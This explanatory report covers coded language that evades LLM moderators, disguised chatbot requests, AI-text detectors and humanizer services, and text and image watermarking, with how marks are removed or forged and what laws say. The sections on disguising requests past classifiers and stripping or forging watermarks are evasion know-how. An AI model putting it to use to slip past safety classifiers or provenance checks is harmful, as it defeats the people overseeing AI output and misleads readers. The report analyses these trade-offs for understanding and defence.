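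Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, gave seven language models two separate tasks: judging whether coded posts contained misinformation, and restoring the original words. They wrote 20 sentences of common COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways at five strengths, changing about 10% of the words at the weakest and about 50% at the strongest, which produced 700 disguised sentences.

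Familiar tricks such as respelling mostly failed. Even with the heaviest respelling, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the sentences, probably because swaps such as "3" for "e" are common enough for the models to recognize. Code words hid the misinformation better, and an average of 2.7 per sentence got half of the sentences past the same model. But they also hid the meaning, and after a single code word the model could restore the original in only 40% of cases. For all seven models, making most sentences unreadable took fewer code words than getting most of them past detection.

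In Fillies and colleagues' formula, the evader chooses the disguise that maximizes U × (1 − D), where U is the share of readers who understand a post and D is the probability that the monitor detects it. Both U and D fall as the disguise gets heavier. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Disguise | Readers who understand | Chance of detection | Readers reached on average |
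|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| Medium | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| Heavy | 30% | 20% | 24% |

Here the evader chooses the medium disguise and accepts a 40% chance of detection, because a heavier disguise would lose more readers than it would keep by lowering that chance. Moderation has cut the post's expected audience by more than half, though it has not stopped the post.

An important limitation of the experiment is that language models also played the readers. A community that shares jokes and history may easily understand a code that a model can't interpret. All seven models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may interpret codes better.

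The 700 sentences also included no innocent ones, so the results show recall but not the false positive rate. This matters because the models still flagged many emoji-filled sentences whose words they could no longer restore, perhaps because the text looked strange. A moderator that works this way would catch some disguised misinformation, but it might also flag the sex educators on TikTok.

Sound-alikes are harder to detect in Chinese than in English. An English respelling such as "Kovit" for "Covid" looks like a mistake, but a Chinese writer can replace a character with another ordinary one that sounds similar. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) tested how well language models detect real insults of this kind from a large Chinese social network and found significant weaknesses. Asking the models to reason step by step could make their results worse, while prompts that used pinyin, the standard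 spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, helped.

Background knowledge can also help models understand coded language. *IYKYK* (2025), which tests whether models can decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups, cites an earlier experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues. The experiment used a glossary of 300 dogwhistles, which are expressions that carry a hateful meaning for insiders but seem harmless to everyone else. A language model explained them better when the prompt included a definition of a dogwhistle.

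A moderator who knows what a word means must still decide why someone used it. *Policy Over Purpose* examines this problem with slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, which can be an insult from one person and a greeting from another. Similarly, a model that correctly interprets "seggs" as "sex" must still determine why the writer used it, which could be to teach a health lesson.

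### From public posts to private requests

Unlike a coded post, which has to make sense to its audience, a coded request to a chatbot only has to make sense to the chatbot. In the table above, the heavy disguise fails because 70% of readers don't understand it. If a chatbot understood it perfectly, U would be 100%, and the heavy disguise would be the best choice, with an 80% chance of success. The user can also see from the reply whether the chatbot understood, and try again if it didn't.

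However, the AI company has an advantage. If the chatbot can understand a disguised request, a classifier of similar ability that sees the same conversation should often understand it too. The results on code words support this, since the models stopped understanding the meaning before they stopped detecting the misinformation. A company loses this advantage if it saves money by using a classifier much weaker than the chatbot, or if it shows the classifier only part of the conversation.

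Moving is also easier for someone who uses AI alone, because they have no audience to lose, whereas members of r/The_Donald lost part of theirs when they left Reddit. The fall in activity after forum migrations is therefore a poor guide to how many people would stop using AI if their account were closed. The Chinese case may be a better guide to what happens when an employer suddenly blocks a chatbot that its staff use every day, because they too would want to keep a familiar tool and could teach one another how to get around the block.

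False positives may affect social media users and AI users in similar ways. A nurse whose questions about overdoses are repeatedly refused may start to phrase them vaguely, as TikTok's sex educators did, which would make it harder for the AI company to tell the nurse from someone planning harm.

An AI output used outside the chat has to work for human readers. A fraudulent email has to persuade its victim, and an essay has to satisfy a teacher. But a student who disguises an AI-written essay only needs to hide who wrote it. Rewording can remove the signs of AI and leave the argument intact, so the student avoids the trade-off that limits coded posts, where hiding the meaning from moderators can also hide it from readers.

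## How do people disguise AI-written text, and how well do detectors keep up?

If a model adds a watermark, a teacher or editor who suspects that AI wrote a text can ask the holder of the watermark key to test it. Otherwise they need a detector that looks for general differences between AI and human writing. People who disguise AI text try to remove those differences. They may delete a few words known as signs of AI writing or pay a service to rewrite the whole text.

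### Detectors that need no key

Many detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect large numbers of human and AI texts and train a program to tell them apart, without specifying which features it should use. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested both. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI text, then retrain it on those texts to lower the false positive rate.

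Other detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. Language models tend to choose likely words, so another model can usually predict their text more easily than human text. These detectors therefore treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. GPTZero, another commercial detector, also considers how much the predictability varies within the text.

Either kind of detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing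 gives 0.5.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit that applies to any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI texts. For any set of possible texts, such as all those containing the word "delve", the share of AI texts that fall in the set can differ from the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

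The texts that a detector flags also form a set, so the detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. The formula gives the area under the highest curve that this limit allows, with recall capped at 1.

If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. A school that accepts a false positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 11% of AI essays with any detector. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and people who disguise AI text are, in effect, trying to shrink it too.

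Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit looks this severe only when a detector judges a single text. If it can judge several texts from the same source together, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless human and AI texts have exactly the same distribution. The number of texts required grows at least in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)), where δ is the TV for one text and ε is the desired AUROC. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number.

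Suppose human and AI texts differ only in that a certain phrase appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. A single text is almost no evidence of whether AI wrote it. If the detector counts the phrase in 100 independent texts from each account, it can catch a little over a third of the AI accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. With 400 texts per account, it catches about 95% at the same false positive rate.

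A social network can often collect hundreds of posts from a suspicious account, but a teacher may have only five essays by a student who used AI for just one of them. Longer essays also help detection because each sentence adds some evidence, but sentences in the same essay resemble one another, so they usually add less than separate texts would.

### Ordinary AI text is easy to detect

The formula doesn't give the size of TV, but tests of detectors give a minimum, since TV must be at least a detector's recall minus its false positive rate. For undisguised AI text, this minimum is now close to 1.

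Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. It used 495 passages written by 99 human authors before ChatGPT and 297 written by three leading models in response to simple requests. Pangram made no errors. GPTZero flagged none of the human passages but missed two of the AI ones. Originality.ai missed one AI passage and flagged 19 human ones (4%).

A detector that flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at which a university would wrongly flag 60 of every 10,000 honest essays. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because each author contributed five passages.

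Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and Originality.ai also did well on longer texts, with false positive rates of 1% or less, but struggled with very short ones.

Independent tests on ordinary text largely support the claims of companies that sell detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) cites claims by the makers of GPTZero and Pangram that their false positive rates are below 1%. When Karr and colleagues ran both detectors on 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, neither flagged any.

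### Deleting the famous signs

The best-known signs of AI writing are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that tried to remove em dashes from its text. The scammers either asked ChatGPT to take them out or appear to have deleted them by hand before publication. People online had been discussing the em dash as a sign of AI for months, and OpenAI concluded that the scammers knew this. This is a single case, but it suggests that some scammers follow public discussion of how to spot AI text.

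*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts and found that hundreds of style words, most notoriously "delve", had become much more common in 2023 and 2024.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. They found that "delve", "intricate" and several similar words started to become rarer again around April 2024, soon after researchers had publicized them as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept rising.

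Geng and Trotta think the words became less common mainly because writers edited them out, rather than because newer models stopped producing them. They cite Leiter and colleagues, who attributed the fall to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the fall began before that release, and papers written with the new model would have appeared later still. Geng and Trotta add that the study naming "significant" had received far fewer citations than the two naming words such as "intricate", so fewer writers would have known to avoid it.

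The timing is good evidence that writers started the decline. It is weaker evidence about the following months, because by then many writers had switched to newer models and developers had had time to train the notorious words out of them. The rise of "significant" fits both explanations, since writers and developers both have little reason to remove such an ordinary word. Both groups probably contributed, with writers acting first. Researchers could measure how much the model changes contributed by having each dated version revise the same old abstracts and comparing the results with published abstracts.

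Researchers kept using AI after they stopped writing "delve". *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates AI use from 379 marker words in nearly 1.2 million papers. If the trend from before ChatGPT predicts that a share p of abstracts will contain a word, and a share q actually does, then AI must have helped with at least (q − p)/(1 − p) of the abstracts, even if every AI-assisted abstract contains that word. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%, which gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

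Counting many marker words together gives a higher figure. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help by December 2025. Much of this may have been light editing, which many journals allow. The estimate also depends on how people would have written in 2025 without AI. Some people have picked up AI vocabulary and others avoid it, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is larger.

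This method can't identify individual AI-assisted papers, but it is hard to evade because writers who delete the best-known AI-associated words still leave many lesser-known ones. Readers also find new signs of AI writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the spread of antithesis, the pairing of contrasting ideas, in papers on language processing.

### A market for rewriting

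Writers who also want to remove the less obvious signs can use a rewriting service, usually sold as a "humanizer". Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that companies advertise these services to school and college students on TikTok and YouTube. Premium tools cost $10 to $20 a month. Some companies sell both a tool that helps teachers find AI text and one that helps students reword it. Because many teachers now check a document's version history, some products fake the slow typing and corrections of a human writer.

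It is unclear how many students use such services to cheat. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at a company that sells both kinds of tool, estimates that all forms of cheating together account for about 10% of students' AI use.

Rewriting can also damage the text. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked whether 11 commercial rewriting services preserved the numbers, names and quoted passages in AI-written texts. Each service changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts that contained any. Most changes affected words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases that nobody had said. But 10 of the 11 services also altered at least one number or name in a fifth or more of the documents.

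A careful user therefore has to check the rewritten text against the original, which uses up some of the time AI saved. Services that fooled detectors more often tended to preserve fewer details, but with only 11 services and 20 texts, the pattern could be chance.

### How detectors do on disguised text

Three independent studies from 2026 tested detectors on both plain and disguised AI text. Epoch AI disguised text by having models imitate particular authors. Karr and colleagues had a model revise or rewrite scientific abstracts, then put the results through one commercial rewriting service. Wang and colleagues took 92 passages by US federal agencies, had models rewrite them in a typical AI style, then disguised the results with an openly available rewriting model.

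| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text caught | Disguised AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | Over 99% | 82% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–2015 abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–2015 abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 56% | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev | 5% | 73% | 57% |
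| Wang and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Binoculars | 5% | 5% | 8% |

In Karr and colleagues' test, the plain AI text included abstracts that the model had only revised, which are harder to detect. Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that the model had written from scratch, and GPTZero caught 84%.

Imitating an author's style helped AI-written text evade detection most in science. All three of Epoch AI's detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages written this way, but no more than 5% of the fiction.

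The rewriting service had a much larger effect, with almost every abstract going undetected. A lower threshold would have helped little, since Pangram's average score for rewritten recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Jabarian had found in 2025 that Pangram remained accurate even on text from rewriting services, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

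These results can both be right, because services differ and their makers keep changing them. Wang and colleagues also report scores from a public benchmark in October 2026, in which seven commercial detectors rated the output of the 11 services. On average, the detectors gave the most evasive service's texts a 96% probability of being human, and the least evasive service's texts 13%. The least evasive service has the same name as the one that defeated both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test. The two tests used different kinds of text, and the service and the detectors may have changed between them. A school can't assume that a detector's published success or failure against rewriting will still hold next term.

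Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both measure how predictable text is. They did badly in Wang and colleagues' test, where disguising AI text made it slightly easier for them to catch. On drafts by 2026 models, their AUROC was below 0.4, meaning they usually scored the human original as more AI-like than the AI version. The drafts imitated an exaggerated AI style, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbot prose. Wang and colleagues got much better results by asking Jev, a general-purpose model, who had written the text. But they chose each detector's threshold using the same 92 human texts, and at its default threshold Jev flagged 24% of them.

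Detector companies report better results on disguised text. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who all work for Pangram's maker, studied 19 rewriting tools in *DAMAGE*. They reported that many detectors failed on the output but that their own new model caught it with few false positives. The company doesn't claim to catch everything. It says some of its internal models detect rewritten text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

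### When the writing is honest

Many users ask AI to improve the wording of their own drafts. Among abstracts revised this way, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Suppose 100 students use AI to polish their own essays, as their school allows, and another 100 have AI write the whole essay and then use a rewriting service. At the rates Karr and colleagues measured on older abstracts, Pangram would flag 64 students in the first group and one or two in the second.

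Student essays may give different numbers, and the revisions went beyond correcting grammar because the prompt asked for at least some rewording. Still, a score that rises with any AI involvement is a poor way to enforce a rule that allows some. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about rules that let scientific reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it. Turnitin, a detector that many schools use, may have a similar problem. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that a researcher tested it on 81 essays and found that it could overstate light AI use and understate heavy use.

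*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) recounts an early finding that detectors flagged as AI-written over 60% of English test essays by non-native speakers but fewer than 10% of essays by native speakers, perhaps because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 newer detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. The detectors' false positive rates on the human-written texts ranged from 0% to 100%. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others, so an author who doesn't know which detector a journal uses can't know whether hiring an editor will raise or lower the score.

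A false accusation can harm students even if they later clear it up. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston who received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her final grade because her professor suspected she had used a chatbot. Some students now record their screens for hours while they do homework, as proof. Fortune (2025) reports that a detector flagged the work of a student who wrote an assignment in his native language and translated it into English with software, not realizing that the software had also altered his wording.

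Turnitin warns schools not to punish students based on its score alone, and told NPR (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. In a YouGov poll, three-quarters of British students who use AI still felt stressed that a detector might wrongly flag their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). Studiosity, which sells support services for students, commissioned the poll.

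Some of these students change how they write. TechSpot describes one who had always written her own work but began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector might flag them, then adjusted the wording. Another subscribed to several AI services and studied how detection works after being falsely accused. According to a writing instructor, some students first tried AI only after hearing that features such as em dashes might trigger their school's detector. These anecdotes don't show how common such behavior is, but in these cases monitoring led people who might not otherwise have used AI to use it.

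Some students who write their own essays also pay for rewriting services because they fear that detectors will flag their work. A better detector that reliably recognized the output of these services would catch them along with students who had disguised a chatbot's essay.

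## How well do watermarks and provenance labels survive removal?

A rewriting service that hides AI text from ordinary detectors also damages a watermark, because detectors and watermarks both depend on word choice. But because the AI company inserted the watermark, it knows exactly what to look for and can calculate how much evidence remains in an edited text.

### Counting favored words

The simplest scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from a list of favored words. A secret key and the preceding word generate a new list for each position, so readers don't notice the model overusing particular words. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the favored words in a text.

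Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on each list. A text of N words written without the key contains about γN favored words by chance. If it contains G of them, its score is

z = (G − γN)/√(γ(1−γ)N)

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked 200-word text should contain about 100 favored words, give or take 7. If a text contains 130, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 scores that high. If editing removes half of the excess, 115 favored words remain and z drops to 2.1. A school that used that score as its cutoff would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest essays.

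A watermark can survive the same editing in a longer text. At the same rate of favored words, an 800-word text contains 520 of them and has a z of 8.5. Removing half the excess leaves a z of 4.2, as high as that of the unedited 200-word text. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text would need 3,200 words to keep a z of 4.2 after editing that removed three-quarters of the excess.

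### Why facts and code carry little signal

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. Unlike a list of favored words, which changes how likely the model is to use each word, SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between likely words. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

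In the simplest form of the method, the model draws two candidates for the next word using its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible word. The model picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full method runs several such rounds.

Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey", and it draws twice and keeps the word with the higher score. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, the model writes "overcast" 75% of the time, because it writes "grey" only when both draws produce it. With the opposite scores, it writes "overcast" 25% of the time. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears half the time, as it would without a watermark. But for any one key, the text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce.

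If the two draws differ with probability d, the winning word's average score is 1/2 + d/4. For "overcast" and "grey", d is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", a model might give "Mathematica" a 99% probability. The draws then differ only 2% of the time, and the average score is 0.505. The excess over 0.5 is about 25 times smaller, so a text made only of such choices would need more than 600 times as many words to give the same evidence.

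Factual passages and computer code are harder to watermark because they often leave little choice of wording. Anthropic says that comments inside code can still carry the mark, since their wording is freer. Short texts are also harder to watermark because they have too few words for the signal to add up.

### What happens when some words change

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. When set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those with 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

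Detection fell steeply when synonyms replaced some of the words in 400-token passages. The figures come from Fan (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. The last column is an estimate of how much of the signal remained, assuming that scores follow a bell curve whose width doesn't change with editing.

| Words replaced | Passages in which the detector found the mark | Estimated signal left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
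| 10% | 66% | 73% |
| 25% | 17% | 37% |

As words are replaced, the watermark signal shrinks faster than the number of original words. In these schemes, a word's score depends on the words just before it, so replacing one word also disturbs the scores of the next few.

By the square-root rule, a passage with a quarter of its words replaced would need about 3,000 tokens to regain the original 92% detection rate. That estimate is probably too low, because the rule predicts that doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens would raise detection from 80% to 98%, but OpenAI measured 95%.

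OpenAI could make the signal stronger, but Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told Fan that stronger watermarks generally leave the model less freedom in choosing words. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words could completely determine the next word, so repeated requests produced less varied answers. TextGrain explicitly limits how much the watermark can reduce this freedom.

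### The 2026 rollout

Companies adopted these methods widely in 2026 because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, it has required AI providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can recognize them as AI-generated. The European Commission says the marks must be effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". People must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

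A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July and 266 by mid-November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the Code is stricter than the Commission's guidelines, because it requires both a watermark and signed metadata, while the guidelines accept a watermark as one of several possible techniques. The Code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

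Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. The law gave providers until December 2 to deal with older models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. By early December, Anthropic's list of watermarked models included many older ones.

OpenAI took a narrower approach, planning to add the textGrain watermark by default only in the EU, to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Business customers using the API can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Google, which started much earlier, has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

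Most people still can't test a text for these marks. On October 7, Google opened a website where anyone can check photos, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) doesn't list text among the formats the site checks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organizations.

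| Company | Default text watermark | Who can test text | What anyone can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, on supported models | Approved organizations | Metadata on files |
| OpenAI | EU only | Approved researchers and expert organizations | Images and audio |
| Google | Gemini text | Not part of the public website | Photos, video and audio |

Companies have a reason to limit access to detectors, because a public tool that helps a teacher check an essay would also let a student check whether a disguise had worked. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that Google bars bulk queries, which makes repeated testing harder. OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

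### Removal tools and users who only edit

Developers released tools to remove Anthropic's AI watermark within days of the company announcing it. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a free program whose developer, a Paris entrepreneur, said the first version took about five hours to build. By August 19, more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked it as a favorite. US searches for removal tools rose 60% in a week.

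It was much less clear whether such programs worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that nobody could verify the developers' claims, because Anthropic had not released a way to detect the mark. Many of the tools deleted metadata or hidden characters, which does not affect a pattern in word choice. The Paris developer's program later began rewording texts too, but with no guarantee that this would remove the watermark.

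This developer supports telling readers where content comes from, but objects that a watermark doesn't show how much of a text AI wrote. A novelist who asks Claude to tidy up a chapter may get the same mark as someone who had Claude write the whole book. Some subscribers canceled over the feature, and fiction writers feared it would hurt their reputations.

Anthropic replied that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detectable. A translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. The company acknowledges that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

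The formula for favored words shows how much AI editing is needed for detection. Suppose 65% of the words the AI chooses are on the favored lists, compared with 50% of a person's own words. If the AI replaces 5% of the words in an 800-word essay, z is only 0.4. If it replaces 30%, z is 2.5, which is high enough for a detector with a 1% false positive rate to flag the essay.

This difference puts some groups at a disadvantage. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xie in which students all followed the same rules on permitted AI help. Essays by non-native English speakers carried stronger watermarks than those by native speakers because the AI changed more of their wording. The detector was right that AI had been used, but a school that treated its result as proof of cheating would punish more non-native speakers for permitted help.

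### Why no watermark can resist everyone

Engineers can make watermarks more robust, but there is a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without clearly damaging the output.

First, the attacker must be able to judge whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original request. Second, the attacker must be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality. A manageable number of these changes must also be enough to turn any good answer into almost any other.

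The attacker can then reach a good answer that is no more likely to test positive than one written without the key. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so for almost any key, only a small share of all good answers test positive. Changes made without knowing the key lead to a nearly random good answer, which is unlikely to be in that small share. The attacker doesn't even need to know which watermark the company uses. The theorem also covers images. In practice, Zhang and colleagues removed three published text watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

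Requests with very few good answers leave little room for a watermark, as with "Mathematica", though random changes could also soon ruin the text. The assumption about judging quality is easier to question, since a student in a hurry may not notice the errors that rewriting services introduce. A determined attacker could do the extra work of checking more carefully.

The main reply to the theorem is that removing a watermark takes this extra work. A watermark that determined attackers can remove may still catch people who won't spend an hour removing it. For the student in the earlier example, a watermark only needs to raise the effort of disguise above 30.

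Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, doubts that text watermarks can make removal much harder. A digital image contains plenty of noise to hide a signal in, but readers can see almost any change to a sentence. OpenAI's results after light editing support this view for short passages. The argument is weaker for long reports and books, because someone would have to change a lot of text and then check it. The theorem doesn't put AI companies in breach of European law, because Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible.

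### Marks on human writing

An attacker may also want to add a watermark to text that no AI wrote. This could make a student look like a cheat, or give a politician grounds to dismiss a genuine document as AI-generated. In work presented in 2024 and described by United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich sent a watermarked model many requests and learned enough about the watermark's pattern to imitate it. They could both remove watermarks and forge them on human text more than 80% of the time, for less than $50.

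The experiment took place before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their watermarks, so its success rate may not apply to those watermarks. But it shows that someone can forge a company's watermark even if the company keeps its key secret. Limiting the number of requests, as the Code of Practice recommends, would make this kind of forgery slower and more expensive.

Even without forgery, an innocent person could have trouble explaining a positive result, since it doesn't show which conversation the text came from. A student who wrote an essay alone couldn't tell from the result whether it came from a translated paragraph, a forged watermark or chance.

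### Labels on images and video

For images and other files, companies add provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use the main standard, C2PA. The signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. Metadata can hold more information than a watermark, such as which program created an image and what edits followed.

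Provenance metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark. According to OpenAI, uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove it. Most people who lose a file's metadata this way aren't trying to hide anything. Metadata is even less useful for text, because it stays with the original file when somebody copies a paragraph into an email.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside the C2PA record, so a screenshot that loses the record may still carry the watermark. Visible marks offer less protection. When OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a logo on its videos in 2025, websites offering to erase it soon appeared. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three of them, and all three removed the logo.

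Labels often fail to reach viewers even when nobody tries to remove them. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its C2PA record intact to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers where it came from. In an audit of several platforms the same year, the publication Indicator found correct labels on only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. Both tests counted only labels that viewers could see, so they don't measure how often platforms kept or read the metadata without displaying it. The tests were also done before the European rules applied, and platforms may have improved since.

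Forging a C2PA record is harder than deleting one, because the forger needs a valid signature. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the device or program that creates it. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, mentions a case in which people had already hacked the system on high-end phones.

### Laws on removal

Laws on marking AI content usually apply to the companies that produce or distribute it, but they differ more in how they treat people who remove a mark.

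| Place | Who must mark or label content | Rule on removal |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI providers, and publishers of deepfakes and some text | No ban in the AI Act on removal by users or on removal tools |
| California | Large AI providers | From 2027, large platforms must avoid stripping provenance data where feasible |
| China | AI services and online platforms | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so |
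| India | Services that let users create or alter synthetic media | These services may not let users remove or suppress labels or metadata |

Edwards, a law professor, concludes that the developer of the removal program in Paris did not violate the AI Act, because the marking duties apply only to providers. Anthropic's terms of service are a more likely obstacle, because they forbid customers to bypass its protective measures. The company could close the account of someone who removes watermarks, or even sue, though Edwards doubts it would risk the bad publicity. California's law has no criminal penalty for individual developers.

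China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, go furthest because they cover individuals and toolmakers as well as companies. They also give users a legal alternative to removing labels. A user can ask an AI service for content without a visible label by accepting responsibility for labeling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Someone making a film poster, for example, can get an image without a visible label, and investigators can still trace it later.

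India's rules, which took effect in February 2026, aim to stop services from offering label removal. That makes removal less convenient but doesn't stop people from using removal programs on their own computers. Even China's broader ban is hard to enforce, because a missing label looks the same whether someone deleted it maliciously or lost it by taking a screenshot.

### Who leaves the marks in place?

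Edwards expects ordinary people to leave automatic marks alone, unscrupulous people to evade them, and people who object on principle to remove them or find services that don't add them. Edwards compares watermarking rules to mandatory labels on spam, which had little success, but still thinks watermarks will mostly survive in everyday consumer and business use.

Past behavior supports the first part of this prediction. After the Snowden revelations, few Americans took up sophisticated privacy tools, and most people in China don't bother to get around the national firewall. Removing a watermark takes effort too, and most users gain nothing from it.

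The line between ordinary and unscrupulous users is less clear in schools and publishing. A student who pays to have AI text rewritten to get past a school's detector will also damage the watermark, perhaps without knowing it is there. Novelists who use AI only for editing may have a stronger motive to remove the mark than someone producing spam, because they have a reputation to lose. Ordinary editing also weakens watermarks, even when the writer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

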